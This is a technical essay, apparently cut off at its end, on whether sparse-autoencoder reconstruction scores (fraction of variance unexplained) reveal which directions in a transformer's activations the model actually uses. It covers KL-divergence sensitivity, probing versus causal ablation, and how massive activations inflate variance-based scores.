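# Does reconstruction error show which directions in a transformer's activations matter?

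## What do reconstruction scores measure, and what makes a direction causally important?

Reconstruction error is the gap between a neural network's internal activations and a simplified copy of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, build such copies to describe a language model's internals in a manageable number of parts. They commonly score a copy by the share of the activations' variance it reproduces. A high score means the copy is close to the original activations, but the model might still behave differently if it ran on the copy, because the rest of the network may respond strongly to some small differences and hardly at all to some large ones.

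### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, then writes to it by adding its result back in. The stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

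The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, one of the units that move information between token positions, often works with only 64 or 128 of them. Each later component therefore responds to a limited set of directions, called its read subspace. If a component's weight matrix maps a direction to zero, a large change to the stream along that direction doesn't affect what the component receives, apart from the effect of the normalisation step before each layer, which rescales the whole vector.

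A direction here is a unit vector $v$ in activation space, and the component of an activation $x$ along it is $v \cdot x$. Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special, because rotating the stream together with all the matrices that interact with it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have to search for meaningful directions.

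One way to compare directions is by variance, which measures how widely the number $v \cdot x$ spreads around its average over many tokens. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the largest variance, PC1, then the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on until it has a full set of axes. The variances along these axes add up to the total variance of the activations, and they are often very unequal. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 alone accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

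### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

Principal components are perpendicular, so a stream can't have more of them than it has dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than that by storing them as overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at any one token. This hypothesis is called superposition, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool built on it.

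The version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained is about as simple as an SAE gets. An encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix $M$, adds a learned offset $b$ and replaces every negative result with zero:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b).$$

The result $c$ is the sparse code, one coefficient per learned direction, most of them zero. A decoder then adds up the learned directions $f_i$, called features, in the amounts that the code gives:

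$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. Cunningham and colleagues examined one feature that is active only on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit of a following "s", as one would expect if the feature helps the model write "let's".

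Later designs change the parts and keep the plan. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with separate encoder and decoder matrices and a penalty on the number of active features instead of their size. TopK SAEs simply keep the $k$ largest coefficients. Delisle and Tan's TopK SAE for GPT-2 has 3,072 features for a 768-dimensional stream and uses at most 64 of them at a token. All of these SAEs learn from the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and nothing in that loss refers to the layers that come afterwards. (Some other SAEs do train on the model's output.)

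### What the score averages over

The mean squared error of a reconstruction is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over many tokens. Its raw value depends on how large the activations happen to be, so researchers divide it by the total variance to get the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 0. A copy that always guesses $\mu$ scores 1, and a really bad one can score higher than that. Variance explained is one minus FVU.

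Because the principal components are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem splits both the top and the bottom of this fraction into separate contributions. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along component $i$ and $e_i$ for the mean squared error along it. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{e_i}{\lambda_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

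Each ratio $e_i/\lambda_i$ is the FVU along one direction, and the overall FVU is the average of these ratios, weighted by each direction's share of the variance. Suppose a space has two directions, with variances 99 and 1. A reconstruction that gets the first exactly right and replaces the second by its average has an FVU of 0.01, so it explains 99% of the variance despite losing all the variation along the second direction.

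Real cases can be more lopsided than this. Delisle and Tan compute a "content FVU" that excludes PC1 from both the error and the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

FVU still correctly measures reconstruction error. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues reported it as a secondary metric and described it as a measure of reconstruction alone, "not taking into account the causal effect of any error" on the model's loss.

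### Two scores under one name

A more mundane problem is that people compute FVU in different ways. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out that two formulas were in use in *StefanHex's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The one above divides the total squared error over all tokens by their total squared distance from the mean. The other divides each token's squared error by that token's squared distance from the mean, then averages the results. Heimersheim found the second formula in SAELens, a widely used SAE library, and SAEBench, an SAE benchmark, and could not think of a natural quantity it corresponds to.

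Take two tokens from a large dataset whose mean is already known. The first lies far from the mean, at a squared distance of 100, and the SAE rebuilds it with a squared error of 1. The second lies close, at a squared distance of 1, with a squared error of 0.5. The ratio of averages is $1.5/101$, or about 0.015, so the SAE explains 98.5% of the variance. The average of ratios is $(0.01 + 0.5)/2 = 0.255$, which makes it 74.5%. The gap can also run the other way. With errors of 50 on the far token and 0.01 on the near one, the first formula gives an FVU of about 0.50 and the second still gives 0.255. (The mean has to come from a larger dataset for the example to work, since two tokens on their own are equally far from their midpoint and the formulas then agree.)

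The average of ratios gives every token the same weight, so a handful of tokens with enormous activations cannot dominate it as they can the ratio of averages. But a token almost exactly at the mean has a denominator near zero, which can make the score very large. The weighting by variance holds only for the ratio of averages. Delisle and Tan use that definition, as do Lieberum and colleagues. Heimersheim mentions a third variant, which computes an FVU for each coordinate and averages those. Its drawback is that rotating the stream changes the score.

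Heimersheim's original experiment mistakenly used one definition of variance explained for clustering and the other for SAEs. It replaced each activation in the small model Pythia-70M with the centre of its nearest cluster, a much cruder description than an SAE gives. Clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched. With a single definition throughout, clustering explained 72 to 87%, comparable to basic SAEs and worse than the better ones. For the SAEs that Heimersheim checked, the two definitions were roughly proportional within a layer, but the ratio differed between layers. Either definition therefore works for ranking SAEs at one layer, but scores from different papers or tools may not be comparable. Even the corrected result is a reason to be cautious about high scores, since a description with one active element per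 token explains most of the variance.

### Sensitivity, causal importance and substitution cost

To ask whether a direction matters to the model, one needs a measure of how much the model's output has changed. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before a change, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

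KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a shift to 0.8 and 0.2 has a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and a shift to 0.5 each has one of about 0.37. An alternative measure is the model's loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence also reflects changes among the other tokens' probabilities, even when the correct token's probability stays the same.

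The sensitivity of a direction $v$ is the change in output per unit of squared displacement along it. To measure it, one moves the activation a short distance $\varepsilon$ along $v$ and divides the resulting KL divergence by $\varepsilon^2$. The distance is squared because KL divergence is at its minimum when $\varepsilon$ is zero, so it grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Sensitivity depends on the later layers and the given activation, not on how far activations usually move along $v$.

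Causal importance does take that into account. It is the change in output when one removes or replaces a direction's natural variation, an operation called ablation. The experimenter may set the component to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input, and this choice can greatly affect the result. For small displacements, causal importance is roughly variance times sensitivity. If the two directions with variances 99 and 1 have sensitivities of 0.001 and 0.5, fixing the first at its average changes the output by about 0.1 nats and fixing the second changes it by 0.5 nats, so the copy that explained 99% of the variance left out the more important direction.

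Substitution cost measures the effect of the reconstruction as a whole. One replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, runs the remaining layers and records the rise in loss or the KL divergence. Lieberum and colleagues used the rise in loss as their primary metric, and their results show that it does not always track FVU. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the separate outputs of attention and MLP sublayers (MLPs are the blocks that process each position on its own). FVU was roughly comparable across the three, but the loss rose consistently more for the residual stream. They conjecture that one sublayer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large relative error in it is a small error in what the rest of the network receives. The arithmetic seems right, since the same fraction of a larger whole is a larger error.

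### Varying, decodable, used

Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse. The first is that activations vary along it. The second is that one can decode information from it, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations. The third is that the model uses it, so that changing the activations along it changes the output.

A probe can decode information that is irrelevant to the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained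 word vectors. In models that started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to 60 to 63%, still above chance.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat always guessing the most common label. Probes could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for that baseline. Deleting the 36 directions involved barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Probes identified fine-grained parts of speech with similar accuracy (89.5%), but deleting the directions for these cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%.

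That second number should be compared with the effect of deleting random directions. Removing parts of speech meant deleting 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 585 random directions already lowered accuracy to 56.5%. Removing grammatical dependencies meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. The phrase-boundary result was measured on words that were present in BERT's input. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, somewhat more than random deletion did.

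The same gap between decoding and use appears in newer models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely they align with a truth-detecting probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1% for random ones. On held-out data the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the 27% figure probably overstates the effect. Choosing features by their activity as well as their alignment raised the flip rate from 6.1% to 17.6%, so part of the apparent gap came from a ranking that ignored how much the features vary.

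Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found that probes could read a target variable almost perfectly from Pythia models after only 1,000 training steps, yet pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. The models might still use the variable through another direction. Heimersheim notes that the direction that best separates two groups of activations tilts to avoid unrelated variation, so it can differ from the direction that carries the concept.

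FVU is evidence about only the first of the three claims. It depends only on $x$ and $\hat{x}$, so replacing every later layer of the model would leave it unchanged but could change every sensitivity. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that even statistics that include the model's outputs can fail to determine the effect of an edit. Suppose an edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed data never differ. One can then add a term to the model that is zero on all the observed data but has any chosen slope in the new direction. The statistics stay the same, but the edit can have any effect. The proof does not apply to someone who has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to the activations. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether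 ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Predictions from linear probes were correct in 17 to 35%.

In two simple cases, a good variance score guarantees that a reconstruction has kept what the model uses. If the error is exactly zero, nothing is lost. If the model were equally sensitive to every direction, a small enough error could not do much harm in any of them. But SAEs leave some error, and models are more sensitive to some directions than others, so whether a reconstruction keeps what the model uses also depends on which directions the error falls in.

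## Why can a good reconstruction score hide a large change in the model's output?

A reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation $x$ has error $\delta = \hat{x} - x$. For small errors, we can calculate exactly how the change in the model's output depends on the direction and length of $\delta$.

### From a small error to a change in the output

The calculation follows the error through the later layers to the logits, and from the logits to the probabilities. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix of slopes with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per dimension of the stream. A small error changes the logits $z$ by

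$$\Delta z \approx J\delta.$$

The model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$, so $\log p_t = z_t - A(z)$, where $A(z) = \log \sum_s e^{z_s}$. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, with no approximation so far,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = A(z + \Delta z) - A(z) - p \cdot \Delta z.$$

The slope of $A$ with respect to the logits is $p$ itself, so the last term cancels the first-order part of the change in $A$. The second-order part remains. Its coefficients are the second derivatives of $A$, which form the matrix $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Therefore

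$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta z^\top F\, \Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_t p_t\, \Delta z_t^2 - \big(\sum_t p_t\, \Delta z_t\big)^2\Big].$$

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every logit by the same amount has no effect on it, and changing the logits of very unlikely tokens has little. The bracket also depends on how confident the model is. With only two possible tokens, it equals $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the gap between their logits. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model gives each token 50% and about 0.01 when it gives one token 99%, so the same change in the gap makes the bracket about 25 times as large in the first case.

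Substituting $J\delta$ for $\Delta z$ gives the result:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^\top F J.$$

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this for any intermediate layer. They study steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour, but the algebra doesn't depend on where $\delta$ comes from. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) derive the same form for changes to a model's input and point out that $G$ is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence. The curvature of the later layers adds nothing to this derivative because it is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero at the original activation.

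The simplest case is the end of the network, where only the matrix that turns the stream into logits remains, so $J$ is that matrix. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) works through this case, starting from the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. It arrives at the same expression because the swap changes only terms of third order and higher.

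For a step of length $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector $v$, the formula becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, v^\top G v$, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) shows that the remainder shrinks like $\varepsilon^3$. Dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ gives the sensitivity of the direction:

$$s(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top G v.$$

Sensitivity is zero when $Jv = 0$. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, call such a direction causally inert.

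### Averaging over inputs

Both $J$ and $F$ change from token to token, so $G$ does as well. Write $\bar{G}$ for its average and $S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$ for the covariance of the errors (strictly, this is the covariance only if the errors average to zero). If the errors are independent of $G$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar{G} S), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(S),$$

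where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The comparison is easier to see along the eigenvectors of $\bar{G}$, a set of perpendicular directions that $\bar{G}$ only stretches or shrinks. With $s_k$ for the average sensitivity along the $k$-th of them and $e_k$ for the mean squared error along it,

$$\text{output cost} \approx \sum_k s_k\, e_k, \qquad \text{squared error} = \sum_k e_k.$$

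A unit of squared error adds the same amount to FVU in every direction, but along direction $k$ it adds $s_k$, the sensitivity in that direction, to the change in the model's output. FVU and the output change are proportional for every possible pattern of errors only if the sensitivity is the same in all the directions where errors occur.

In GPT-2 Small, the output is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for 100 contexts at each of four layers, and the largest eigenvalue was typically 49 to 95 million times the smallest. The best approximation to $G$ that treats all directions as equally sensitive had a relative error above 97% at every layer. These figures describe single contexts, and averaging over many contexts should reduce the differences somewhat, because the sensitive directions vary from one context to another.

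### Variance times sensitivity

Suppose an experimenter deletes principal component $i$ by fixing the activation's component along it at its average. The mean squared error is then the variance $\lambda_i$, and the change in the model's output is variance times sensitivity, $\lambda_i s_i$, where $s_i = \tfrac{1}{2} v_i^\top \bar{G} v_i$. When several principal components are deleted, their separate changes add up, because the components are uncorrelated and the cross terms average to zero. An SAE's errors along different components can be correlated, so the cross terms may raise or lower the total. Setting a component to zero instead of its average replaces $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_i + m_i^2$, where $m_i$ is the average. Zero ablation can therefore change the output far more than mean ablation when a direction has a large average.

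The rule is older than its use on language models. In *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018) studied how to approximate a function of many variables by a function of fewer. They measured the squared error in the output instead of a KL divergence. For normally distributed inputs, they proved that this error is at most the sum of variance times sensitivity over the dropped directions, where sensitivity is now the average squared slope. For linear functions, the error equals that sum. Unlike the derivation above, the theorem doesn't need the dropped part to be small. But the bound is for the best possible function of the remaining variables, whereas an experimenter who substitutes a reconstruction has to use the model's existing layers.

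*Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient Covariance* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) addresses the same problem in fluid dynamics. Engineers often simplify a simulated flow by using principal components or an autoencoder to keep the coordinates with the most variance. The forecasts can then fail because some flows amplify small disturbances along the dropped coordinates. Otto and colleagues instead choose coordinates by balancing variance against sensitivity.

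Variance and sensitivity both depend on a coordinate's units. Stretching a coordinate by a factor of 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and divides its sensitivity by 100, so their product stays the same. Ignoring normalisation, one could similarly stretch a direction in the residual stream tenfold in everything that earlier layers write, and shrink it tenfold in everything that later layers read, without changing the model's outputs. Rotating the stream leaves the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) unchanged, but this stretching would change it, sometimes by a lot. FVU therefore depends partly on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

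The formula also limits how far the cost can stray from the squared error. For a single small error,

$$s_{\min}\,\|\delta\|^2 \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; s_{\max}\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are half the smallest and half the largest eigenvalue of $G$. The lower limit is nearly useless in practice, since some directions have almost no sensitivity. The upper limit shows that a small error is safe only if the largest sensitivity is modest. Zahm and colleagues show that keeping the top principal components amounts to minimising a limit of this kind, with the worst-case sensitivity applied to every direction. Their own limit, which uses each direction's sensitivity, is never larger. (They note that a smaller upper limit does not prove that the actual error is smaller.)

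### A worked example

Take a space with three directions, A, B and C, whose variances are 96, 3 and 1. Their sensitivities are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5 nats per unit of squared error. The total variance is 100, so each unit of squared error adds one percentage point to FVU. Compare three reconstructions:

| What the reconstruction loses | Squared error | FVU | Output cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the variation along C | 1 | 1% | 0.5 |
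| All the variation along B | 3 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 5% of the variance along A | 4.8 | 4.8% | 0.0048 |

The reconstructions rank in the opposite order by FVU and by how much they change the model's output. The one that explains 99% of the variance changes the output about 100 times as much as the one that explains 95.2%. Even losing A completely, which would raise FVU to 96%, would change the output by only 0.096 nats.

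With a largest sensitivity of 0.5 and a total variance of 100, the worst-case change in the model's output, in nats, is 50 times the FVU. Guaranteeing a change below 0.01 nats would therefore require an FVU below 0.02%, or more than 99.98% of variance explained. Stretching C tenfold, as described above, would raise its variance to 100 and lower its sensitivity to 0.005. Losing C would still change the output by 0.5 nats, but the FVU would now be about 50%.

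The numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues measured larger gaps between the extremes of $G$ than the gap between A and C. In several of the models that Delisle and Tan measured, PC1 has an even larger share of the variance than A does.

The blog post *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?* (mongoobi, 2026) reported a reversal in real SAEs and proposed $G$ as the explanation. The SAEs used eight active features at a time on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. After training on 10 million tokens, the larger model's SAE explained 15 percentage points more variance, but the smaller model's SAE did better on loss after substitution in all four runs. The reversal was gone after 100 million tokens. By then the larger model's SAE still explained 9.6 points more variance, while the difference in the loss measure was only 0.009, and mongoobi took this tenfold gap as a sign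 of remaining distortion. That seems weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect a share of variance and a difference in loss to be the same size, and the two models have different sensitivities to begin with.

### Where the approximation fails

The derivation assumes small errors, but if an SAE leaves a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, its errors may not be small. In the two-token example from the previous section, the formula becomes less accurate for larger changes in the logits. When a model moves from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.030 nats and the true divergence is 0.037. For a move from the same starting point to 0.5 each, it gives 0.22 when the true value is 0.37. It can also overestimate the divergence: for a move to 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 0.26 when the true value is 0.14. The example covers only the step from logits to probabilities,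 and the later layers are also nonlinear.

Wang and colleagues calculate a distance within which the remainder is guaranteed to be small. In their tests on small artificial models, the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than this distance, depending on the model's size. The steering direction they computed from $G$ was still almost identical to the true best direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.997. $G$ can therefore give good steering directions well beyond the guaranteed range, but these tests don't show that it predicts the size of the KL divergence there.

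If real activations lie in the middle of flat regions, $G$ underestimates the effect of larger errors. For example, suppose a neuron in a later layer is off at $x$ and needs a displacement of 2 along some direction to switch on. Its slope at $x$ is zero, so it contributes nothing to $G$, but a displacement of 3 in that direction activates it.

The opposite happens when the output oscillates quickly with a small amplitude. Zahm and colleagues give the example of a sum of sine waves, one per input direction. Suppose there are two directions, each with variance 1. The slow wave has amplitude 1 and frequency 1, and the fast wave has amplitude 0.5 and frequency 4. Dropping the slow wave causes a mean squared error of 0.43, and dropping the fast one causes 0.125. Variance times average squared slope is 0.57 for the slow wave and 2.0 for the fast one, so this measure ranks them in the wrong order.

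Averaging over inputs also assumes that errors are independent of sensitivity. Suppose sensitivity is 0.1 on half the tokens and 0.9 on the other half, and the squared error is 2 on one of these halves and 0 on the other. The mean squared error is 1 and the mean sensitivity is 0.5, so multiplying them gives an estimated output change of 0.5. The actual change is 0.1 if the errors fall on the insensitive tokens and 0.9 if they fall on the sensitive ones, but FVU is the same in both cases. Attention also carries information from each activation to later positions, so a full account has to include the effect on the predictions there. Substituting reconstructions at many positions at once adds cross terms between their errors.

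### What normalisation layers do to errors of length

Some large reconstruction errors have little effect on the model's output because of normalisation. Before each attention or MLP sublayer, the model divides the activation vector by a measure of its size (layer normalisation also subtracts the average coordinate first). If a reconstruction only shortens the vector by 10%, the next sublayer receives the same input as it would from the original. The squared error is still 1% of the vector's squared length, which can add noticeably to FVU if the token's activation is very long.

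Wang and colleagues point out that the skip connection, which carries the stream past each sublayer, also carries the error forward. Suppose the original vector has length 10 and the next sublayer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The result points about 26.6 degrees away from the original direction. If the reconstruction points the same way as the original but has length 9, the sublayer still adds 5, and the angle becomes 29.1 degrees. Later layers then receive a slightly different mixture of old and new information. An error in length alone leaves the output unchanged only when the final normalisation and the logit matrix are the only steps left.

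Normalisation divides by length, so a sideways error of a given size changes a sublayer's input ten times less when the activation is ten times longer, and the squared effect is 100 times smaller. Tokens with very long activations can therefore have large errors, which dominate the mean squared error, but low sensitivity to those errors. This systematically violates the independence assumption and makes FVU overstate the damage on these tokens relative to ordinary ones.

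### Loss on the actual next token

Unlike the KL divergence discussed so far, the rise in loss, the other common measure of a substitution's effect, has a first-order term that does not cancel, so it behaves differently for small errors. The slope of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability for each token and $y$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. This slope is zero only if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1.

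If a reconstruction changes the probabilities of two possible next tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss rises by 0.12 nats when the likelier token comes next and falls by 0.69 nats when the other does. Weighting these changes by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an average rise of 0.037 nats, which is the KL divergence. KL divergence is the average rise in loss if the next token is drawn from the original model's distribution. Real text isn't drawn from that distribution, so a reconstruction can lower the loss on many tokens while changing the predictions considerably. Over a large dataset, the first-order terms in the loss change cancel only to the extent that the reconstruction's errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes.

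The gradient of the loss is still useful for estimating sensitivity. Squaring its dot product with the error, then averaging over next tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, gives exactly $\delta^\top G \delta$. mongoobi proposed a similar error measure that uses the actual next tokens.

### The case for the score

The algebra allows a direction to have both high variance and high sensitivity, and training may give more variance to the directions that the model uses. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way this could happen. In a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix to produce an output $h$, each training step moves $h$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss at $h$. These gradients are noisy, so over many steps they spread $h$ out, mostly along the directions where gradients are large. Weight decay, which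 shrinks all the weights a little at each step, pulls $h$ back in proportion to its size. When the two effects balance, the mean square of $h$ along each direction is proportional to the mean squared gradient along it.

Suppose instead that sensitivity in the worked example follows the squared gradient, with each direction's sensitivity equal to 0.001 times its variance. Losing all of C then changes the output by 0.001 nats, losing all of B changes it by 0.009, and losing 5% of the variance along A changes it by 0.46. FVU now ranks the three reconstructions in the right order, so choosing between them by FVU would give the correct choice. The two measures are still not proportional, because losing 5% of A changes the output 460 times as much as losing C, but its FVU is only 4.8 times as high.

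Ziyin and colleagues prove the full alignment only under strong conditions, including that training has settled at a local minimum. They explain that real training tends to break the alignment because the conditions together require the weight updates to stop fluctuating, which does not happen at ordinary batch sizes. In their partly aligned cases, variance follows some power of the squared gradient. In one case the power is minus one, so the directions with the most variance have the smallest gradients. Their theory also covers only the output of a single weight matrix, while the residual stream adds up the outputs of many. The theory makes it plausible that variance and sensitivity agree, but it doesn't justify assuming that they do.

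In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026), of the compression company fraQtl, added small amounts of noise along each of GPT-2's 768 principal components and found roughly the same sensitivity for all of them when averaged over tokens. If the sensitivities were equal, FVU would be proportional to the change in the output for small errors, which would support the score even more strongly. Salfati instead concludes that importance is spread broadly over the directions and none is safe to discard. This doesn't follow, because the effect of discarding a direction depends on its sensitivity multiplied by its variance, and the variances are very unequal. The measurement may also hide differences in sensitivity, because it averaged changes in the log-probability of the next token, which can be positive or negative and so can cancel.

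FVU can correctly compare reconstructions even when sensitivities are very unequal, as long as their errors are spread over the directions in the same proportions. If one SAE's errors have the same pattern as another's but half the mean square, both the squared error and the resulting KL divergence are halved. Liu and colleagues work out the special case of small errors that are equally likely to point in any direction, where the average KL divergence is the squared length of the error times the average sensitivity. Two SAEs of the same design at the same layer, one trained for longer than the other, might have errors in nearly the same proportions. There is less reason to expect this of SAEs trained with different losses, or on different layers or models.

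## How far can a few high-variance directions inflate the score?

Weighting by variance matters most when one direction holds nearly all of the variance, because a reconstruction can then score almost perfectly by reproducing that direction accurately. The middle layers of many language models are close to this extreme because a handful of tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates.

### Massive activations

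Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They loosely define a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the layer's median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 activations for a short sentence meet this definition. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations in this model always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) locates them in coordinates 138, 378 and 447.

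Massive activations usually appear together with attention sinks. An attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many heads put the surplus weight on one or two uninformative tokens, called sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two are connected. One or two early sublayers write the extreme values into the residual stream, the middle layers barely change them, and a few sublayers near the end cancel them by adding their negatives. In between, the extreme values account for almost all of the length of each vector that contains them, so normalisation produces nearly the same vector whatever the token was. This gives attention heads a fixed target for their surplus weight.

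The values of the massive activations hardly vary. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) at 5.47 on one dataset, while setting them to zero made it infinite. They therefore work like constants stored at a few tokens.

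A large activation that is nearly constant across the tokens where it occurs can still dominate the variance, because the variance is taken over all tokens. The coordinate is near 2,557 at a few tokens and near zero at the rest. If 1% of tokens have the large value, the coordinate's variance is about 65,000, while an ordinary coordinate's is below 1. A reconstruction based only on which tokens have the large value, giving 2,557 at those tokens and zero everywhere else, would explain 99.7% of this coordinate's variance.

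Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long vector forces a single direction to dominate. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The direction of the first vector captures all of $M$ and some fraction $\alpha$ of $R$. The best single direction does at least as well, so its share of the total squared length satisfies

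$$\text{share} \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 127 others, the share is at least 98.7%, even when $\alpha$ is zero. The theorem measures lengths from zero rather than from the average activation, but this makes little difference when the lengths are so unequal. In LLaMA3-8B, deleting the first MLP's output for the first token kept that token's activation at most twice as long as the others, and the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction.

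Models don't need such large values to predict text well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and added a second normalisation step to the output of every sublayer in one of them. The largest activation was 520 in that model, compared with 3,818 without the extra step. Attention sinks were about as common by their measure (44.7% compared with 46.0%), and perplexity was slightly better, at 9.8 compared with 10.1. The share of variance along the top direction depends partly on an architectural choice that has little effect on what the model can do.

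### An earlier warning from cosine similarity

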